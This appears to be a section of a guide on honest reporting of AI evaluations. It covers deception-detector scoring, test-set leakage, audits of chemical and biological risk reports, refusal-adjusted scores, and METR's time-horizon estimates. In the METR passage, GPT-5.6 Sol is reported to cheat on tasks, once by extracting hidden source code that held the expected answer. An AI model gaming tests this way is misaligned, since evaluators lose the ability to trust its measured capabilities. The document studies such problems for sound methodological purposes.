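Suppose the old detector is a language model whose verdict on the same answer can change from run to run. Suppose also that 40 of the 200 answers are hard for this detector, and it mislabels each of them 90% of the time. It mislabels each of the other 160 answers 15% of the time. In an average run, it makes 36 errors on the hard answers and 24 on the others, which gives the 60 errors that the team put in its suite.

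The old detector got none of the 60 right on the run used for selection, by definition. On a fresh run, it would again mislabel about 32 of the 36 hard answers but only about 4 of the other 24, so it would get about 24 of the 60 right even though nobody had improved it.

The new detector also gets 24 of the 60 right. If the team compared this with the selection run, it would report a rise from 0% to 40%, all of it an illusion. The repair is to select the cases on one run and then score both detectors on fresh runs, ideally several for each. Here is what the team might find with one fresh run:

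| Why the old detector went wrong | Answers | Old detector's errors | New detector's errors | Keyword rule's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deceptive answer leaves out a key fact | 22 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| An honest answer hedges heavily | 18 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| An honest answer quotes a false claim to reject it | 12 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| No clear reason | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| All | 60 | 36 | 36 | 34 |

The new detector is no better on the failure suite as a whole. It may be better on hedged answers, but a drop from nine errors to four is too small to be sure. Its eight-point gain on the full test comes from the 140 answers outside the suite, where it makes 8 errors and the old detector would make about 24 on a fresh run. The new detector has become more consistent without getting better at the hard answers, which the team could only discover by reporting the suite and the full test together.

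Fresh runs remove the effect of luck, but the old detector is still at a disadvantage because the suite is made up of cases it tends to get wrong. The keyword rule makes the fewest errors in the table, although it is the worst of the three on the full test. Even a coin flip would make only about 30 errors. If the old detector always gave the same verdict on a given case, fresh runs would make no difference, and it would score zero on its own failures.

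A fairer comparison selects cases that some other system, not in the table, got wrong. Alternatively, it can pool the failures of every system being compared, then use fresh runs for any system whose answers vary. If two detectors each gave the same verdicts on every run, the pool would contain the old one's 60 errors and 8 more that only the new one makes. The old detector would get 8 of the 68 cases right and the new one 24. The difference of 16 is the same as on the full test, because the pool leaves out only cases that both get right.

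Published comparisons may need the same care. In 2025, OpenAI created its test sets on mental health and emotional dependence for the launch of the same model update it assessed with them. On mental health, the default ChatGPT model's score rose from 0.251 in August to 0.944 in October. The August score is above zero, so the set probably contains more than that model's recorded failures, and such a large rise is unlikely to be mostly luck. But if OpenAI chose many of the cases because the August model handled them badly, the comparison would still exaggerate the improvement.

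The GPT-5.5 card also reports results on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it makes more claims per response. A fair comparison would need new GPT-5.4 answers to the same questions, because its flagged answers would include errors it doesn't usually make.

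### Training on the suite and keeping part of it private

A developer who finds a failure should try to fix it, and training on similar cases is a sensible way to do so. But if the developer trains on the suite itself, the model may learn those cases without getting better at others of the same kind. This can also happen by accident when published cases end up in training data collected from the web. Dong and colleagues add that an agent with web access can look up the answers during the test, and that a company may reuse its evaluation logs for training.

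Developers can end up with a method that suits a suite unusually well even without training on it. DeAction, a guardrail for computer-use agents, reportedly classified 84% of actions correctly on the benchmark its developers introduced with it. In *OSGuard*, the same guardrail with the same underlying model scored 58%, slightly below an ordinary prompt. Part of the drop may come from the labels, since the original benchmark sorted actions into two classes and OSGuard uses three.

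The usual protection is to split each group at random before publication, release one part and keep the other private. Near-copies have to stay in the same part. If a later detector gets 27 of 30 public answers right but only 15 of 30 private ones, it has probably learned the published cases. A difference of three or four answers could easily be chance. Artificial Analysis, which publishes an index of model capability, has added more private test sets to prevent gaming, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

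Outsiders can't find mistakes in a private set's labels, and they have to trust whoever runs it. Publishing a hash of the set in advance would at least let them confirm later that nobody altered the cases, and an independent organisation could hold the set and do the scoring. The holder also needs to limit how often developers can submit, to keep them from tuning towards the scores.

Even a private set becomes less useful as developers fix the failures in it. Dong and colleagues recommend replacing old tasks on an announced schedule and numbering each version. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, so the evaluator should rerun the old system and the simple alternative on every new version. Publishing a private set after retiring it lets other people check the labels behind the earlier scores.

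## Writing and checking the headline table

The invented team can now replace its single line, "70% to 78%", with a full scorecard. The accuracies are the ones given earlier, and the two new columns on the right separate the two kinds of error.

| System | Accuracy on the same 200 answers (95% interval) | Caught, of 100 deceptive answers | Wrongly flagged, of 100 honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
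| Always answers "honest" | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Keyword rule (best of 12 on separate answers) | 68% (61 to 74) | 55 | 19 |
| Old detector | 70% (63 to 76) | 74 | 34 |
| New detector (best of 12 on separate answers) | 78% (72 to 83) | 73 | 17 |
| *For reference only:* same detector trained on true labels | 82% (76 to 87) | 80 | 16 |

The team prints two lines under the table:

- Gain in accuracy: 8 points over the old detector (3 to 13) and 10 points over the keyword rule (2 to 18).
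- Known failures: the new detector missed 19 of 22 deceptive answers that leave out a key fact, in a set chosen from the old detector's errors. On 100 Spanish answers it got 71 right and the old one 73, too few to tell them apart.

The intervals for the two detectors overlap, which could make the gain look like chance, so the gain needs its own interval. This paired interval lies above zero.

The error columns change the interpretation of the result much more. The new detector catches 73 deceptive answers and the old one caught 74, so the whole gain comes from halving the false alarms. This helps a team whose reviewers spend too much time checking honest answers, but not one that wants to catch more deception.

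Even this comparison may be incomplete. Many detectors give each answer a suspicion score and flag everything above a cutoff. If the team lowered the new detector's cutoff until it also flagged 34 honest answers, it would probably catch more than 74 deceptive ones. A team that cares most about catching deception should use separate data to set cutoffs that give both detectors the same false-alarm rate, then compare how many deceptive answers each one catches.

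### Four ways to print the same gain

| Wording | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|
| "8 points more accurate than the old detector" | Whether a current user should switch |
| "10 points more accurate than a keyword rule" | Whether somebody with no detector should run this one or just write a list |
| "27% fewer errors" | How much less time people will spend on the detector's mistakes |
| "67% of the gap to the oracle closed" | Whether to pay for true labels |

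All four are correct, but a team that chose among them after seeing the results would be tempted to report the last. Many readers would take 67% to mean that the problem is two-thirds solved, although the detector still misses more than a quarter of the deceptive answers. A paper that reports "27% fewer errors" should also give the raw counts, 60 and 44.

The safest headline sentence gives the raw scores and the reason for the change: "Accuracy rose from 70% to 78% because the detector flagged fewer honest answers as deceptive; it did not catch more deception."

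### How an average hides a regression

Suppose the team also tests both detectors on answers from three other kinds of chatbot, with 200 answers in each test.

| Test | Old detector | New detector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 70% | 78% | +8 |
| Customer service | 72% | 79% | +7 |
| Coding help | 69% | 78% | +9 |
| Medical advice | 81% | 71% | −10 |
| Average | 73% | 76.5% | +3.5 |

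A hospital that saw only the last row of the scorecard would install a worse detector, which makes 58 errors on medical answers where the old one made 38. The team should print the largest drop next to the average and name the test it came from.

With many tests, though, at least one will usually show a drop by chance. If two detectors were equally good and disagreed on 32 of the 200 answers in each test, the worst of ten tests would show a drop of about four points on average. A four-point drop in one test out of ten is therefore to be expected, but a ten-point drop needs an explanation.

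The Evaluation Cards system that Reuel and colleagues published in June 2026 makes it easier to trace an average back to the scores behind it. It files each result under five levels: a family of benchmarks, any composite index that includes the benchmark, the benchmark itself, a subset of its questions and the scoring rule. One of their examples is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. The full path shows that this is accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, as listed by Artificial Analysis, and not on the whole of MATH, as the short version suggests.

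### The STREAM standard and its first audit

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Besides the human baseline, the criteria cover the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the number of questions and runs, the uncertainty of the score, an example question and the result that would overturn the developer's conclusion. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a bad test can rate highly if it is described well.

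Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped to write STREAM, and some of the ratings needed judgement. For most tests, two of them rated the report separately before the group settled any differences. They also invited each company to object before publication. The reports came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it.

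For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one test in the three reports met the criterion fully or in part. Individual tests met fewer: the best-documented one met 11 of 20 applicable criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. Developers could therefore improve a lot by copying each other. These were among the most detailed reports of the time, so the average developer was probably doing worse.

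All three reports used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI and Anthropic gave scores for human experts, but Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was better than a virologist. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the six chemical and biological tests in Google DeepMind's report, Gemini beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

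The virology comparison flatters Gemini, however. The experts had taken a harder version of the test, in which they had to identify every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. Reed and colleagues point out the mismatch. A baseline borrowed from another study is much cheaper than a new one, but it needs the same questions and the same answer format. (The Gemini report did better than the other two on uncertainty, since it alone gave confidence intervals for this test.)

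The answer format can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single option. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in the harder format, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format may not have been able to distinguish between them. OpenAI named the format it used, but a reader would have needed to know the test well to see why it mattered.

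### Conclusions that no result could overturn

None of the three reports said what specific result would have falsified its conclusion. This is arguably a bigger gap than a missing baseline, because a baseline helps little if nobody knows which side of it counts as safe. OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat its expert baseline on three of four biology tests, yet judged that the model had not reached the level of risk that would require stronger safeguards. That judgement could be right, since answering questions is easier than making a pathogen, as the trial of novices in a laboratory suggests. But critics of company reports reasonably complain that they present high scores and a reassuring conclusion with little reasoning to connect the two.

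A falsification condition can be short. The invented team could write, "We will stop recommending the new detector if it beats the keyword rule by less than five points on our next 800 answers." A developer testing for biological risk could state the score at which it would stop ruling out a dangerous capability, and what further evidence it would then need. The number may be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders can dispute it before the next model is released.

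### Scores with and without safeguards

A chatbot that gives no dangerous help may not know how to help, or it may know and refuse. These cases call for different precautions, because somebody may find a way round the refusals. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should therefore report scores both without and with safeguards. They illustrate this with four models from 2024:

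| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The knowledge column alone makes o1 and GPT-4o look equally dangerous, and the compliance column alone makes o1 look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro. Together, the columns show that GPT-4o was the most worrying of the four models and that o1's safety depended heavily on its refusals. If someone had stolen o1 and trained it not to refuse, it would still have had its knowledge.

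Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used multiple-choice questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. The first column is therefore a stand-in for a true test without safeguards. Guessing would score about 25% on these questions. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from somebody trying to build a weapon. They call their thresholds for danger (60% correct and 20% compliance) arbitrary, and the models are long out of date, but the argument for printing both columns does not depend on these numbers.

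Refusals also distort capability scores when evaluators don't report them separately. In one of its pre-release tests, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some biology test sets. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 28 of the other 40 right. It scores 28% if refusals count as wrong and 70% if the evaluator leaves them out. Its score with no refusals could be anywhere from 28% to 88%. The 70% is often the better guess, but it would be too high if the model refused the most dangerous questions and those were also the hardest. An evaluator comparing two models can at least include each model's score on the questions both answered.

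### One model with three time horizons

When METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the choice of scoring rule changed the result by a factor of 24. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

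| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top row would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The bottom row is nearly seven working weeks. The two rows differ by more than four and a half doublings, far more than one generation of models usually gains over the last.

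Each rule for scoring runs with cheating has a problem as a measure of ability. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can underestimate the model's ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding the answer key. Excluding such runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five working years.

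METR printed all three estimates and considers none of them robust. This is the right way to report such a result, and a headline table with only "11.3 hours" would have been badly misleading. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. A summary of that conclusion should cite this evidence rather than the time horizon. It should also give the rate of cheating, because frequent cheating is itself a safety finding.

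The number of attempts can matter almost as much as the treatment of cheating. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills with one attempt per task, and about 0.72 after recalculating for several attempts. Either figure could be right for some purpose, but the table has to show which one it is.

### System cards and outside tests in 2026

The audit by Reed and colleagues covers reports from spring 2025, and the evidence about later ones is less complete. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives readers more context than a list of scores would, because it includes an estimate for ordinary traffic and a note on a faulty test of hateful content.

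SecureBio, an outside tester, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier models in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). For these tests, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions, so the results are closer to what a user could get after bypassing the filters. In another report, SecureBio adds scores for human experts but warns that the experts often answer only a subset of the questions. This makes the human score less certain, and it may bias the comparison if the subset was easier or harder than the rest.

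In its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put Z.ai's claims next to its own results in the summary table. Others could copy this layout. Z.ai placed the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding for a similar amount of generated text. CAISI found its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, but agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. The side-by-side layout makes it much easier to notice that Z.ai's comparison covers coding while CAISI's covers overall capability.

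Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company runs a wider range of tests and uses more outside testers. That range is valuable, but it doesn't mean that each score has a baseline. The institute's earlier comparison of eight companies (Future of Life Institute, 2025) is more useful for spotting missing tests. It reports that Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered biological risks but not chemical ones. A scorecard should include a row for each untested risk and mark it "not tested", because readers rarely notice a missing row.

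Outside testing has limits too. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on private information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What public results leave out

Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The settings most often missing were the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries included none of these basic settings, while the outsiders' entries included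 16.6% of them on average.

Only 1.8% of model–benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. This threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of the differences are probably due to chance, especially on short tests. Even so, a baseline score copied from someone else's table could easily be off by as much as the claimed improvement, so evaluators should rerun the baseline system themselves.

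Independent reporting was more common for safety benchmarks than for general ones, which is encouraging. Some of the missing settings, like some of the missing documentation, may exist but not have been collected.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposed a short summary format to make evaluation reports easier to reproduce, find and hold to account. The similarly named Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, collects existing records automatically, partly because evaluators have rarely kept up with filling in new forms.

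### Official guidance on baselines

In guidance published in July 2026, NAAIMES recommends baselines and says that they should themselves be statistically robust. If experts get 30 of 50 questions right, the 95% confidence interval for their 60% score is about 46% to 72%, so a model that scores 65% has not clearly beaten them.

The guidance does not cover tests of refusals and other safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, or the interpretation of results, which is a large gap for safety reports. It does not tell evaluators to run an agent that does nothing or to try a keyword rule. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, which is broader than requiring any particular baseline.

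NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of AI 800-2, a voluntary US guide, in January 2026 and asked for comments by the end of March. One of the guide's three sections covers analysis and reporting. The NAAIMES guidance from July still links to the draft. A companion publication on statistics, introduced in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, warns that common methods can mix up different meanings of performance. The invented team's 78% is exactly the share of these 200 answers that the detector labelled correctly. It needs an interval only if the team uses it as an estimate for similar answers.

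The most specific advice on baselines for agents still comes from researchers. The checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* includes statistical significance, guidance on interpretation and suitable baselines. None of the ten popular benchmarks the paper assessed met every reporting item, and eight had design weaknesses that their developers did not acknowledge.

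### Cost, clutter and hazardous detail

The objection about cost is stronger for some rows than for others. Running a system that does nothing and recording the number of cases usually take very little time. Recruiting virologists or training another large model can be too expensive for a small evaluator, and STREAM allows for this by accepting a justified alternative to a human baseline. An evaluator with little money should start with the trivial baseline, a simple alternative and a fresh run of the old system. The expensive rows are worth the money when a decision depends on them, such as whether to pay for true labels or whether a model has passed expert level.

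Companies often test models under commercial deadlines, as McCaslin and colleagues note, and a long checklist could also take hours away from the tests. But much of what the audit found missing would have taken only a sentence to report, and a developer can reuse most of the text for its next model.

Readers want to understand a headline table in a minute, so clutter is a fair complaint. Policy staff told Reuel and colleagues that they had little time to piece together technical details, so the researchers' system shows each record both as a plain summary and with full settings. A written report can do the same by keeping the headline table to five or six rows and moving the other baselines and tests to an appendix. A row may move only if the table gives the same impression without it. For example, leaving out the keyword rule would have been indefensible if it had scored 77%.

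The objection about hazardous detail is stronger for test questions than for reference scores. An example question about weapons could teach a reader something dangerous, while an expert average of 60% reveals very little. STREAM recommends that developers withhold dangerous details from the public, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. Readers then have to trust the body, but that is better than relying on the developer alone.

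The line on known failures is harder to settle. Publishing that a detector misses deceptive answers that omit a key fact could help somebody evade it, but a customer who doesn't know this may rely on the detector where it is weakest. Writing "No known failures" would be false, and leaving the line blank would suggest that there are none. The team could instead publish the overall miss rate, give customers the details in confidence, and publish those details once it has fixed the fault.

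### Checks for a reader

A reader with only a few minutes should do these checks in order, because a problem found in an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. Find out what one case is, how many there were and which end of the scale is safer.
2. Look for the score of a system that guesses, does nothing or refuses everything. If the result is close to it, stop there.
3. Read how the evaluator scored refusals, cheating, crashes and repeated attempts, and ask whether another reasonable rule would change the conclusion.
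4. Check that every row used the same cases, answer format and grader. Be wary of a starting score or human baseline copied from another source.
5. Compare the result with the strongest simple alternative, and check that it had a fair amount of tuning.
6. Turn every percentage improvement back into raw scores. For a share of a gap, find both ends of the gap.
7. Look at the interval for the difference between the systems, and at how many versions the evaluator tried before choosing this one.
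8. Split the average by test and by type of error, and find the largest drop.
9. See which safeguards were on, and whether there is a score with them off.
10. Read the known failures and the tests that showed no difference. If there are none, ask whether anybody looked.
11. Find the result that would have changed the evaluator's conclusion, and who could have stopped the report from being published.
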